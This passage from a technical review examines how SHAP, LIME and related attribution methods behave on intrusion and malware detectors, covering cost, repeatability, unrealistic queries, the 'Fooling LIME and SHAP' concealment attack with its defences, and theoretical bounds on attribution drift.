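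Repeatability looks better than in 2020, at least for SHAP. *Extending XReason* (2025) reports that repeated runs of SHAP on intrusion data gave identical results, and El-Mahmoud and colleagues found the same for SHAP, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. LIME's top features were also perfectly repeatable in six of their 12 settings. But when they made LIME's samples obey the rules of network protocols, the average overlap in those six settings dropped to 0.575. They don't report their random seeds, so a fixed seed may have produced the perfect scores.

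*Extending XReason* compares SHAP and LIME with formal explanations, which are minimal sets of features that guarantee the verdict. The average rank correlation with the formal explanations was only 0.14 for SHAP and 0.18 for LIME. These low correlations are a reason not to read a SHAP ranking as a list of what the verdict requires, but they don't prove that the SHAP values are wrong. In the toy file, the malicious verdict is guaranteed only if a and b are present and c is absent, so the formal explanation contains all three features. The zero-baseline Shapley value of c is nevertheless zero, and both answers are correct.

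### What exact explanations cost

The largest change since 2020 concerns tree ensembles, for which TreeSHAP needs no sampling of coalitions. Tolay (2026), in *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, measured its cost and stability on a dataset of traffic from internet-connected devices. The three tree-based detectors were almost equally accurate, but the time to explain 5,000 flows varied enormously:

| Detector | Time for 5,000 explanations | Per explanation | Overlap of top five features after a small change |
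|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 1.5 s | 0.3 ms | 0.78 |
| Single decision tree | 5.6 s | 1.1 ms | 0.87 |
| Random forest | 701 s | 140 ms | 0.89 |

Explaining the random forest's predictions took 476 times as long as explaining XGBoost's. The forest's deeper trees and 25-times-larger saved model account for only part of the difference. At these speeds, explaining all 3.1 million test flows would take about 15 minutes for XGBoost and five days for the forest.

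Explaining only the flows that the detector flags halves the work on a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless flows, but it leaves out every missed attack. Tolay therefore also explains unflagged flows whose attack probability exceeds a low threshold (0.0065 for XGBoost). This covers about 95% of the missed attacks and still requires 23% fewer explanations than explaining every flow. In the original data, where attacks make up most of the traffic, the reduction is less than 3%.

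The last column of the table shows how much the explanations vary without an attacker. Tolay made small random changes to nine continuous features of 100 flows, scaled to 1% of each feature's interquartile range. He kept only the altered flows that had the same verdict and an attack probability within 0.05 of the original. The overlap is the number of top-five features shared by the original and altered flows, divided by the number of distinct features in their two lists. The median overlap for XGBoost was 4/6, or 0.67, which corresponds to one of the five features being replaced.

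This turnover comes from how the trained model responds to small changes, whereas with KernelSHAP some of it would be sampling noise. For all three detectors, attribution sizes also changed more for attack flows than for harmless ones. A monitor that treats every change in the top five features as a sign of tampering would therefore raise many false alarms, particularly with XGBoost.

### How far to trust the deletion test

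The results of a deletion test and the attributions it evaluates both depend on how features are removed. Under the conditional rule, the toy file's most important feature is c, which the file doesn't have. Setting c to zero changes nothing, so the conditional ranking fails the first step. Its scores after one, two and three deletions are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. The zero-baseline ranking looks much better because its scores fall sooner, to 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. But if the tester flips the top feature instead, as Fan and colleagues do, c becomes 1, the score falls to 0.3 and the verdict is reversed, so the conditional ranking passes the first step.

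Areas from different detectors are not comparable either. The toy detectors f and f₂ have identical, exact attributions for this file, but deleting a lowers the score to 0.2 on f and only to 0.6 on f₂, where b alone is enough for a malicious verdict. The explanation of f₂ therefore gets a worse result even though it is just as accurate. So KernelSHAP's areas of 0.891 on Drebin+ and 0.565 on Mimicus+ do not show that it describes the PDF detector more accurately.

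Deleting features can also create inputs that no real file or flow would produce, such as a connection with packets but no bytes. One alternative is to leave the top features out of training as well as testing, as *A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security* (2025) does for intrusion detectors. The retrained detector receives every feature it was trained on, but it is a different detector and may rely on other features instead.

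In Tolay's data, for example, XGBoost's own importance measure was heavily concentrated on a feature called Number, which has a median of 10 for harmless traffic and 100 for attacks. When Tolay retrained the detector without it, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell only from 0.98560 to 0.98557. Number would therefore look irrelevant in a retraining test, although the original detector used it heavily. The test measures whether the data contain a substitute for a feature, which helps when designing a detector but doesn't explain an alert from one already in use.

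A good deletion score is also weak evidence that an explanation helps anyone. On VulDeePecker, the methods highlighted many semicolons, brackets and equals signs. Deleting these may well change the network's score, but an analyst learns almost nothing about a security flaw from them. Warnecke and colleagues concluded that the network had probably overfitted its training data, so the explanations were more useful to its designers than to analysts. Similarly, explanations of Mimicus+ showed that it relied heavily on counts of JavaScript elements. These elements appear in 88% of the malicious PDFs and 6% of the harmless ones, and an attacker might evade the detector by hiding or avoiding them.

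Kalakoti and colleagues came closer to analysts' needs by asking the Tallinn team which five features matter most for judging an alert. On average, LIME's top five included 53% of the team's choices, SHAP's 47%, Integrated Gradients' 34% and DeepLIFT's 68%. Kalakoti and colleagues take this agreement as validation of the methods. It suggests that analysts would find many of the explanations familiar, but if a detector relies on an artefact, a faithful explanation should disagree with the analysts. Testing whether attributions improve decisions would require giving analysts the same alerts with and without attributions, which neither Tolay nor El-Mahmoud and colleagues did.

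## Queries on inputs that no real file or flow could produce

A deletion test can give a detector a connection that has packets but no bytes. LIME and the common versions of SHAP routinely create similar inputs because they fill in removed features without checking the new values against the ones they keep. For example, TCP packets carry flags such as SYN and FIN, but UDP has no flags. If an explainer keeps a flow's protocol, UDP, and draws its flag counts from a TCP flow, the detector receives a UDP flow with TCP flags. If it keeps a mean packet size of 900 bytes and draws the maximum from a flow of small packets, the maximum may be only 200 bytes. No program that extracts features from traffic would output either vector. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives an example of the same problem in census data, a person who has never married and is also a husband.

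The detector returns a score for these inputs too, and that score enters the attribution like any other.

### Scores that training leaves open

Training fits a detector's scores to examples but doesn't determine its score for a combination of features that no example has. Suppose half of all flows are UDP without flags and score 0.9, while the other half are TCP with flags and score 0.1. Let p be the detector's score for a UDP flow with flags and q its score for a TCP flow without them, neither of which appears in the training data. Under the marginal rule, the Shapley values for a UDP flow are 0.2 + (p − q)/4 for its protocol and 0.2 − (p − q)/4 for its lack of flags.

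| Detector | p | q | Protocol | Lack of flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the protocol | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Uses only the flags | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Needs either trait to raise an alarm | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Extrapolates wildly | 1 | 0 | 0.45 | −0.05 |

All four detectors agree on the score of every flow in the data. In the first two rows, the marginal rule correctly shows which feature the detector uses. In a neural network, however, p and q are by-products of training that nobody chose or tested. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) therefore calls the marginal rule an uncontrolled way to study a model.

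Frye and colleagues tested how often explanations go wrong on a task close to intrusion detection. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features each, all noisy readings of one hidden value that is either 0 or 1. In 1% of the points, the first five features centred on the opposite value. An isolation forest, a standard anomaly detector, found these outliers with 100% accuracy, so a correct explanation should give the five largest attributions to the first five features. Under the marginal rule, a quarter of the explanations failed this test when there was little noise, and two thirds failed at the highest noise level. The marginal rule combines features from different points, which breaks the correlations that define a normal point and so creates outliers. The conditional rule made far fewer errors, but the experiment used the exact conditional distribution, which nobody knows for real traffic.

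When one feature can be computed from others, a model's owner can also hide what the model depends on. Some intrusion datasets store the maximum, minimum and range of packet sizes. If a detector uses the maximum, the owner can rewrite it to compute that value as the minimum plus the range. Every real flow keeps its score, but the maximum's Shapley value under the marginal rule drops to zero. Frye and colleagues achieved a similar effect by retraining a neural network that predicts income from census data, with a penalty for any change in the output when the person's recorded sex changes. The new network made the same prediction as the old one for 98.5% of people and was equally accurate. Its marginal attribution for sex was zero, while the conditional rule gave similar explanations for both networks.

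### A detector that recognises the explainer

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploit the same freedom more directly. They combine a model f that an adversary wants to deploy with a harmless-looking model ψ:

e(x) = f(x) if x looks like real data, and ψ(x) otherwise

"Fooling LIME and SHAP" describes an attack in which a biased classifier f answers real inputs and a harmless classifier ψ answers the explainer's perturbed ones. The attacker perturbs real records the way LIME or SHAP would, then trains a random forest to separate the originals from the perturbed copies. Because the explainer mostly gets ψ's answers, its explanation describes ψ instead of f.

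The setting was a fairness audit in which the model f used only race or gender to predict reoffending, violent crime or credit risk, and ψ used one or two decoy features. The table shows how often the attack stopped the sensitive attribute from ranking first in the explanation.

| Dataset | LIME, one decoy | SHAP, one decoy | SHAP, two decoys | Agreement with f on real data when built to fool SHAP |
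|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 100% | 84% | 67% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 71% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | not tested | 80% |

In one LIME explanation, the attack changed the coefficient of race from −0.42 to 0 and the decoy feature's coefficient from 0 to 0.42. The attack worked equally well at LIME kernel widths from 0.15√d to 0.95√d.

SHAP's queries are harder to recognise than LIME's because they combine values from real records. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) reports a replication in which the random forest identified LIME's queries with a balanced accuracy of 99% and SHAP's with 71% to 85%. When the forest mistakes a real input for a query, the input gets ψ's answer, which is why the models built to fool SHAP disagreed with f on 9% to 25% of real inputs. A malware detector with that many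 wrong verdicts would probably fail an ordinary accuracy test. The models built to fool LIME agreed with f on all real inputs, so such a test would not expose them.

The follow-up *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) states that the adversary owns the model and the victim is an auditor. For a security product, the adversary would be the supplier or an insider, not someone who only submits files and can't change how the detector answers. A supplier might want to hide, for example, that its detector always accepts files signed by a business partner.

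A supplier may not need this attack. If a product accepts only files or traffic, customers can't submit their own feature vectors, so the explainer has to run inside the product, and the supplier can simply display a false explanation. The attack matters when customers run their own explainer on a model they have bought or can query with feature vectors. These customers can still compare real inputs, such as two working apps that differ in one permission. The random forest would be unlikely to classify either app as an explainer's query.

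### How much two detectors' explanations can differ

Lin and colleagues turn these examples into a general bound, their Theorem 2. For two detectors f and f′ with d features,

‖φ(f, x) − φ(f′, x)‖₂ ≤ 2√d × gap(f, f′)

where the gap is the largest difference between the two detectors' scores. For the baseline and marginal rules, it is the largest difference over all conceivable inputs. For the conditional rule, it is the largest difference over inputs that can occur in the data.

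If the scores differ by at most g on every input the explainer might use, their averages also differ by at most g, so the value of each coalition changes by at most g. A marginal contribution is the difference between two coalition values, so it changes by at most 2g. A Shapley value is an average of marginal contributions, so it also changes by at most 2g. With d features, the attribution vector changes by at most 2g√d.

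The detector that uses only the protocol and the one that uses only the flags have a gap of 0 on the data and 0.8 overall. The theorem therefore guarantees that their attributions are equal under the conditional rule, but allows a distance of up to 2.26 between them under the marginal rule, where the actual distance is 0.57. For a phishing detector with 48 features, a gap of 0.01 limits the change in attributions to 0.14. If the detector recognises the explainer and answers its queries in the opposite way, the gap is 1 and the limit is 13.9, which is too large to rule anything out.

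Lin and colleagues give a related bound for two detectors that agree on all realistic inputs and output scores between 0 and 1. If a share Q of the explainer's queries for a coalition is realistic, that coalition's value can differ between the detectors by at most 1 − Q. When the explainer keeps only the protocol of the UDP flow, half of its queries have impossible flags, so the coalition's value can vary by up to 0.5, depending on p.

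The guarantee for the conditional rule is fragile because it depends on the largest gap. Agreement on 98.5% of the data, as in the census example, doesn't limit the gap on the other 1.5%. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, prove that if two models agree only within a region that holds less than all of the data's probability, no multiple of their gap within that region bounds the change in the coalition values, whether the rule is marginal or conditional.

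Evasion can also break Lin and colleagues' assumption that the input being explained could have come from the data, because an attacker can combine traits that no earlier file had. Two detectors that agree on all past files may score the new one differently, so by efficiency their attributions must also differ. According to another theorem by Lin and colleagues, the conditional rule also makes attributions more sensitive to changes in the input.

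### Keeping every query within the rules

El-Mahmoud and colleagues define the permitted inputs by a list of rules instead of by the data. There are four kinds:

- **Domain:** durations and packet counts are not negative, and the protocol is one of the allowed values.
- **Order:** the maximum is at least the mean, and the mean is at least the minimum.
- **Protocol:** fields that exist only in TCP are zero for all other protocols.
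- **Derived values:** a stored range equals the maximum minus the minimum.

An input is rule-valid if it satisfies every rule. The valid-query invariance theorem concerns two detectors that give the same answers to all rule-valid queries. If an explainer uses only rule-valid queries to explain a rule-valid input, it returns the same explanation for both detectors.

To prove this, we run the explainer on both detectors with the same input and random numbers. The first query is the same in both runs because the explainer has not yet received any answers. It is rule-valid, so both detectors give the same answer. Each later query depends only on the input, the random numbers and the earlier answers, so it and its answer are also the same in both runs. The explainer therefore ends both runs with the same records and computes the same attributions. For the converse, suppose the answer to one rule-breaking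 query affects the explanation. Changing only that answer then changes the explanation, even though the detector's answers on all rule-valid inputs stay the same.

For methods that use gradients, the theorem requires equal gradients as well as equal scores. If the rules require v to be zero, the functions f(u, v) = 0 and g(u, v) = v have the same value on every input that follows the rules, but their slopes in v are 0 and 1, so a gradient method can still distinguish them.

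The theorem is almost true by definition, since an explanation can't depend on answers that the explainer never received. It is useful because users can check whether any query broke a rule. El-Mahmoud and colleagues show that, for random queries, the probability that the two explanations differ is at most the probability that a run contains a rule-breaking query. This bound is weak unless violations are extremely rare. If each LIME query independently has a 1% chance of breaking a rule, a run of 5,000 queries is practically certain to contain a violation.

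One advantage of defining permitted inputs by rules instead of data is that correct rules allow every real flow, even if an attacker has altered it and nothing like it appears in the data. But the theorem then requires the detectors to agree on every input the rules allow, including many that no traffic has ever produced, and tests on recorded traffic can't show that they do.

In the two-feature example, the rules forbid a UDP flow with flags. An explainer can repair such a query by setting the flags to zero, and after that repair the score p no longer affects the attributions. But the rules allow a TCP flow without flags, so the protocol's attribution still depends on q, ranging from 0.425 when q is 0 to 0.175 when q is 1. A dishonest supplier could hide deceptive answers among inputs like this TCP flow, which obey the rules but don't occur in the data.

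A further rule that every TCP flow has flags would wrongly exclude null scans, in which an intruder probes a machine with TCP packets that have no flags set. Attackers often send traffic that breaks the usual conventions, so the rules have to cover everything the feature extractor can output, including its output for malformed traffic. El-Mahmoud and colleagues define a stricter standard, under which an input is valid only if some packet trace or flow record produces it, but in their experiments they check only the rules.

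Repairing a query can also overwrite a feature that the coalition keeps. If the coalition keeps the flags of a TCP flow but the explainer draws UDP as the protocol, the repair sets the flags to zero. The Shapley values are then those of another game, in which keeping a feature doesn't always preserve its value.

### Results on four intrusion datasets

El-Mahmoud and colleagues built protocol-aware versions of four explainers and compared them with the standard versions on neural networks, random forests and XGBoost models. For LIME, they sample a protocol from the training data and the discrete features from flows with that protocol, add random noise to the continuous features, and repair any violations of the protocol's rules. For KernelSHAP, they use harmless flows as background and repair every query. TreeSHAP and DeepSHAP, SHAP's version for neural networks, use the same background without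 repairs. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT use a training example close to the decision threshold as their reference instead of a vector of zeros. Therefore, only the LIME and KernelSHAP versions are sure to follow the protocol rules.

The table shows LIME's results. Repeatability is the overlap of the top features between runs, averaged over the three types of detector. Faithfulness, shown here for the neural networks, is the correlation between the size of a feature's attribution and the fall in score when the feature is replaced by its mean.

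| | NSL-KDD | CIC-IDS-2017 | UNSW-NB15 | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability, standard | 0.18 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Repeatability, protocol-aware | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Faithfulness, standard | −0.05 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| Faithfulness, protocol-aware | 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.14 | −0.30 |

Standard LIME was perfectly repeatable for all three types of detector on the last two datasets, while the protocol-aware version averaged 0.575 in those six settings. In the other six settings, the protocol-aware version was always more repeatable, averaging 0.58 against 0.31 for standard LIME. The protocol-aware version was thus about equally repeatable in both groups, on average. Standard LIME's perfect scores were confined to two datasets but occurred with every type of detector, which strengthens the suspicion that they come from the experimental set-up.

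Faithfulness changed sign in five of the 12 settings, including all four with neural networks, and four of the five changes were from positive to negative. SHAP's faithfulness on the neural networks hardly changed, from 0.63 to 0.62. It isn't clear that the sign changes count against the protocol-aware version, because replacing a feature with its mean can itself break the rules. El-Mahmoud and colleagues extend their theorem to such tests. If a test uses rule-breaking queries, its result can depend on answers that have nothing to do with real traffic.

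None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the rules, because the protocol-aware versions also use different samples, backgrounds and references. The study doesn't measure how often the standard explainers break a rule, and it doesn't publish the full list of rules for each dataset.

El-Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the rules against evasion attacks, using two standard methods with full knowledge of the neural networks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves each feature by a fixed step in the direction that increases the detector's error, and projected gradient descent (PGD) does the same in many small steps. With changes of up to a tenth of each feature's range, FGSM caused errors on 63.7% of the inputs that the networks had classified correctly. The rule repair reduced this rate to 51.5%, and reduced the rate for PGD from 74.6% to 58.8%.

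About a fifth of the successful evasions therefore disappeared once the vectors had to obey the rules. This suggests that attacks on unconstrained vectors overstate the danger, as Pierazzi and colleagues warned. It doesn't show that repair works as a defence, because the attacker didn't adapt to it. An attacker who knows the rules can search only for evasions that already obey them, so the repair changes nothing. El-Mahmoud and colleagues leave this attack to future work.

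They then compared the attributions before and after the repaired FGSM attack using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. Averaged across attack strengths, the protocol-aware versions of DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients scored highest, at 0.45 and 0.41. With protocol-aware queries, SHAP fell from 0.22 to 0.12 and LIME from 0.15 to 0.13, so these queries didn't keep these explanations stable under attack.

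The protocol-aware LIME was better at identifying the features the attacker had changed. Its top-feature score on this measure rose from 0.064 to 0.152, while standard SHAP scored zero. But FGSM normally changes almost every feature, so these scores depend on which features count as changed.

The extra checks increased the time for a LIME explanation to about 1.7 seconds, 14 to 18 times as long as before. For XGBoost, they increased the time per SHAP explanation from 0.1 milliseconds to two seconds, which would be far too slow for a detector that explains thousands of alerts a minute.

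### Removing features without leaving the data

The conditional rule avoids unrealistic queries without a list of constraints, but it needs the distribution of the removed features given the ones that remain. One can estimate this from matching records when there are ten yes-or-no features, but with hundreds of features there are usually no exact matches.

Frye and colleagues offer two ways to learn the distribution. A generative model can fill in the missing features and then serve any detector trained on the same data. Alternatively, a second neural network can learn to predict the detector's score from a partial input. It has to be trained anew for each detector, but needed about ten times fewer queries. On a dataset of ten yes-or-no features, where they could also compute the lowest achievable error, the results were:

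| Method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Lowest achievable | 0.0436 |
| Network that predicts the score | 0.0441 |
| Generative model | 0.0536 |
| Marginal rule | 0.0634 |

The second network came very close to the optimum. It also had the lowest error on the three larger datasets, where the optimum is unknown. The method also helps against a deceptive supplier, because the second network learns from the detector's scores on complete, real inputs, so the detector never receives an artificial query that it could recognise. However, the network has to extrapolate when an evading file is unlike anything in the training data.

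Taufiq and colleagues propose a compromise called ManifoldShap, which draws replacement values as the marginal rule does but discards every query outside a chosen region of realistic inputs. They tested it on two features with a correlation of 0.85 and a model that uses only the first. The conditional rule wrongly ranked the unused feature higher for more than 30% of the inputs, ManifoldShap for 4%, and the marginal rule for none. They then changed the model's behaviour in a region that contains only 0.1% of the data. After this change, the marginal rule ranked the unused feature higher for more than half of the inputs, and ManifoldShap did so for about 10%.

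Taufiq and colleagues also repeated the audit attack by Slack and colleagues, and ManifoldShap never ranked a decoy first. But the test used the same classifier to define the region of realistic inputs and to determine where the model would give deceptive answers, so ManifoldShap discarded exactly those answers. A real auditor would have to define the region without knowing how the supplier had defined it.

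The size of the region is also a compromise, because a larger region brings the attributions closer to those of the marginal rule and readmits some unrealistic queries, while a smaller one excludes more unusual inputs, which in security may include the attacks. For perfectly matched features, such as the protocol and the flags above, ManifoldShap gives 0.2 to each, as the conditional rule does.

### Catching a deceptive detector

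Carmichael and Scheirer try to detect the deception from the answers. They compare the verdict on each query with the verdicts on its 15 nearest real neighbours. The query's score is

D_other / (D_other + D_same)

where D_same is the distance to the farthest of these neighbours with the same verdict, and D_other is the distance to the farthest with the opposite verdict. The score is 1 if all 15 share the query's verdict and 0 if none do. If the explainer's queries have much lower scores than ordinary inputs, the model is probably treating them differently.

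On the three fairness datasets, this test caught every attack without a false alarm when the threshold was set correctly. For SHAP, any threshold from 0.00 to 0.12 worked. For LIME, it had to be between 0.11 and 0.12, because an honest model on one dataset reached 0.11 and a deceptive one on another reached only 0.12. An auditor with a new dataset could easily miss such a narrow range.

A second procedure discards queries with low scores and draws new ones until it has enough. With this filter, the explanations mostly identified the sensitive attribute again, although in one LIME experiment the attribute rose only to second place. The filter assumes that similar inputs get similar verdicts. A legitimate malware detector may reverse its verdict when a single feature changes, and the filter could then remove the queries that reveal this.

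Both procedures need many queries to the model and a set of realistic inputs that the auditor gathers independently. Gathering these inputs is easier for security teams than for a fairness auditor, because security teams usually have plenty of their own traffic. Carmichael and Scheirer did not test a model that gives deceptive outputs only occasionally, which would be harder to detect.

In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) suggest multiplying each feature's LIME coefficient by its SHAP value, hoping to combine the strengths of the two methods. In their replication of the COMPAS experiment, LIME worked until the classifier that recognises queries reached an F1 score of about 0.75, then failed abruptly. SHAP began to fail at about 0.5 but declined slowly. The product also worked until about 0.75, then declined more gradually than LIME.

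Chauhan and colleagues used classifiers trained to recognise LIME's or SHAP's queries, but didn't build a deceptive model aimed at the combination. They also didn't check whether the product of LIME's coefficients and SHAP's values explains honest models well. If LIME gives a feature a coefficient of zero, as it did for race in the example from Slack and colleagues, the product is zero however large the SHAP value is, so a supplier who fools LIME alone can hide the feature.

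## How far an attribution moves when the input is perturbed

An evasion attack changes an input from x to x′, and the attributions usually change with it. The attribution drift is the Euclidean distance between the two lists of attributions, ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖. A theorem gives an upper bound on the drift if the detector is smooth, and the efficiency axiom gives a lower bound if the evasion succeeds. With dozens of features, these bounds are so far apart that the actual drift has to be measured.

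### An upper limit for smooth detectors

Theorem 2 of Lin and colleagues compared the explanations of two detectors for one input. Their Theorem 1 compares the explanations of two inputs by one detector. It assumes that the detector is Lipschitz continuous, which means that some constant L satisfies

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

for all pairs of inputs. L is the steepest slope of the score in any direction. For a logistic regression with coefficient vector β, it is at most ‖β‖/4, because the logistic curve is never steeper than 1/4. Most neural networks have such a constant too, although it is hard to compute.

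The proof starts with one coalition S. Under the baseline or marginal rule, the replacement values don't depend on the input, so the explainer fills in the features outside S the same way for x and x′. Each pair of completed inputs differs only in the features in S, so their scores differ by at most L‖x − x′‖. The averages f(x_S) and f(x′_S) therefore also differ by at most L‖x − x′‖.

The remaining steps are the same as for Theorem 2. Each Shapley value changes by at most twice this limit, so the drift over all d attributions satisfies

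‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ 2√d · L · ‖x − x′‖

Lin and colleagues derive the factor 2√d from the matrix that turns the 2^d coalition scores into d attributions. For Shapley values, the absolute entries in each row add up to 2. Squaring these d row totals, adding them and taking the square root gives 2√d. They prove that the factor is the same for every linear method whose attributions always lie between a feature's smallest and largest marginal contributions. Removing one feature at a time is such a method, so replacing SHAP with it would not improve the guarantee.

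Shapley values do better under a different matrix norm. Theirs is √(2/d), the lowest for any method of this kind that also satisfies efficiency. But the bound on the change in attributions is this norm times the length of a vector containing the changes in all 2^d coalition scores. With 48 features, that length can be 16.8 million times the largest single change, which makes the bound too loose to be useful.

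LIME's usual version for numerical features can break the limit even on a linear detector. In the earlier example with four bins, its coefficient changed from −0.13 to +0.13 between connections lasting 9.9 and 10.1 seconds, where the theorem would allow a change of only 0.016.

### The extra term for conditional removal

Under the conditional rule, the replacement values depend on the features that the coalition keeps. Editing the input therefore changes f(x_S) in two ways. The kept values change, which has an effect of at most L‖x − x′‖ as before. The distribution of the replacement values also changes, and Lin and colleagues limit this effect with two more constants:

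- **B** is the largest absolute score the detector can return, which is 1 if the scores are probabilities.
- **M** limits how quickly the distribution of the removed features changes with the kept ones. When the kept values move by some distance, the probability of any event among the removed features may change by at most M times that distance.

The theorem then holds with L + 2BM in place of L. If the scores are probabilities, subtracting 0.5 from each one leaves all Shapley values unchanged and reduces B to 0.5, so L + M is enough.

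M is zero if the features are independent and grows as they become more correlated. For two normally distributed features with unit variance and correlation ρ, the formula of Lin and colleagues gives M = ½√(2ρ/(1 − ρ²)). This is 1.5 for a correlation of 0.9, 5.0 for 0.99, and infinite for perfectly correlated features. Byte and packet counts are strongly correlated in real traffic, so M can easily matter more than L.

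The extra term reflects a real weakness, because an attacker can alter the explanation by editing a feature that has no effect on the detector. Suppose x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.9, and the score rises by 0.1 per standard deviation of x₁ but does not depend on x₂. If an attacker raises only x₂ by one standard deviation, neither the score nor the marginal attributions change. Under the conditional rule, x₂'s attribution rises by 0.045 and x₁'s falls by the same amount, because a higher x₂ makes a higher x₁ more likely.

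Lin and colleagues tested the theorem on a logistic regression with four normally distributed features. They applied random perturbations of 50 different sizes to 50 test inputs. The largest drift stayed below the theorem's limit under all three removal rules and was highest under the conditional rule. This largest drift grew in proportion to L when they rescaled the coefficients. With two perfectly correlated features, the limit for the conditional rule was infinite, but the measured drift was moderate.

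### When the upper limit is informative

If scores lie between 0 and 1, every Shapley value lies between −1 and 1. Each attribution can therefore change by at most 2, so the drift is at most 2√d for any detector and any edit. Theorem 1 improves on this bound only if L · ‖x − x′‖ is below 1.

Suppose an attacker moves each of 48 features by 0.3 standard deviations. The input then moves a distance of 0.3 × √48 = 2.08, so L has to be below 0.48 for the theorem to lower the maximum drift. A logistic regression with 48 equal coefficients meets this condition if each is at most 0.27, but at 0.27 the theorem lowers the maximum only from 13.9 to 13.5.

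The theorem gives an especially weak bound for successful evasions. If an edit lowers the score by Δ, then L · ‖x − x′‖ must be at least Δ, so the bound on the drift is at least 2√d · Δ. For an evasion that lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.3 with 48 features, the bound is at least 8.3.

Actual drift can be much smaller than the theorem's limit. If the detector sums 48 equally weighted features and the attacker moves each one by the same amount, the limit is 96 times the actual drift. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their limits are conservative, because a single constant L must cover the steepest part of the detector. They suggest deriving local limits for particular perturbation sizes.

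Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, replace the worst-case condition with a probabilistic one. They require the Lipschitz condition to hold for only a share 1 − α of random pairs of nearby inputs drawn from the data. With zeros as the baseline, the two attributions then differ by at most the same bound, 2√d · L · ‖x − x′‖, for a share 1 − β of the pairs. Here β can be larger than α because the explainer also queries inputs with zeroed features, where the detector may be less smooth.

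This version allows the detector's output to change steeply in a few places, but it guarantees little under attack. The attacker doesn't draw x′ at random and has good reason to look for those places.

### The least that an evasion must change

Efficiency provides a limit in the other direction. With a fixed baseline b, the attributions of the original input sum to f(x) − f(b), and those of the edited input sum to f(x′) − f(b). Subtracting one from the other eliminates f(b), so the changes in the individual attributions must add up to the change in score. If the score falls by Δ, the Euclidean length of these changes is smallest when all d of them are equal. Each attribution then falls by Δ/d, which gives

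‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≥ Δ/√d

This argument doesn't require a smooth detector. It also works for the marginal and conditional rules if the background distribution stays the same, and for KernelSHAP's estimates, which satisfy efficiency exactly.

For Δ = 0.6 and 48 features, the minimum drift is 0.087, with each feature's attribution changing by 0.0125. That change is a quarter of the 0.05 sampling error that took about 296,000 queries to guarantee, so an analyst could easily mistake it for noise. An attacker who wants to conceal an evasion would try to spread the change evenly across features.

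The toy file shows that the minimum is attainable. Adding c lowers its score from 0.9 to 0.3 and changes the zero-baseline attributions of a, b and c from 0.45, 0.35 and 0 to 0.25, 0.15 and −0.20. Each falls by 0.20, so the drift is 0.6/√3, or about 0.35, which equals the minimum. The attacker edited only c, but the attributions of a and b fell by the same amount, so an analyst with both explanations could not tell from the changes which feature the attacker had edited.

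LIME doesn't satisfy efficiency and so has no such minimum. An evasion that stays inside its bins needn't change the explanation at all.

### Why tree ensembles fall outside the theorem

A tree's score jumps at each threshold, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant L. Suppose a detector with a single split returns 0.2 for connections shorter than ten seconds and 0.8 for all others. Connections of 9.999 and 10 seconds differ by 0.001 seconds in duration and 0.6 in score, so L would have to be at least 600, and a closer pair on either side of the threshold would require a larger L. Duration is the only feature, so by efficiency its Shapley attribution also jumps by 0.6.

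Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, extend every threshold of a tree across the whole input space, which divides the space into a grid of boxes. They prove that marginal Shapley values, and the values that TreeSHAP computes without background data, are constant within each box, so they can change only at its boundaries. Conditional Shapley values can vary within a box.

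Some of these grid lines pass through regions where the score is the same on both sides, and the attributions can jump there too. Suppose a tree returns 0.8 if a flow has both a long duration and a high byte count, and 0.2 otherwise. In the background data, half of the flows are long and half have a high byte count, independently of each other. A flow with a low byte count scores 0.2 whatever its duration, but its marginal attributions depend on which side of the duration threshold it falls:

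| Flow | Score | Attribution of duration | Attribution of byte count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the duration threshold | 0.2 | −0.075 | −0.075 |
| Just above the duration threshold | 0.2 | +0.075 | −0.225 |

A tiny edit thus reverses the sign of one attribution and triples the other without affecting the score.

A common measure of stability is the largest ratio, among nearby points, of the change in attribution to the distance from the input. It becomes unreliable when the attribution jumps at a threshold. Pala and García-Cuesta (2024) show in *Combination of Weak Learners eXplanations to Improve Random Forest eXplicability Robustness* that the ratio grows without limit as a neighbour approaches the input from the other side of the threshold, however small the jump. They instead average the ratio over evenly spaced neighbours with the same verdict as the input.

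A forest's SHAP values usually vary more smoothly than a single tree's because they are averages of its trees' SHAP values. In a forest of 200 trees, a jump of 0.6 in one tree's attribution moves the forest's by 0.003. Pala and García-Cuesta average only the trees that vote with the forest. They report steadier explanations, but the attributions no longer satisfy efficiency for the forest's score.

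Tolay measured how much small random changes to network flows shifted their TreeSHAP values, again keeping only changes that left the verdict the same and the score nearly the same. The table shows the normalised sum of absolute changes in the attributions, averaged over about 100 flows per detector. The percentages are the scale of the perturbations relative to each feature's interquartile range.

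| Detector | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | Attack flows at 1% | Harmless flows at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.064 | 0.097 | 0.126 | 0.144 | 0.048 |
| Single decision tree | 0.120 | 0.162 | 0.203 | 0.279 | 0.046 |
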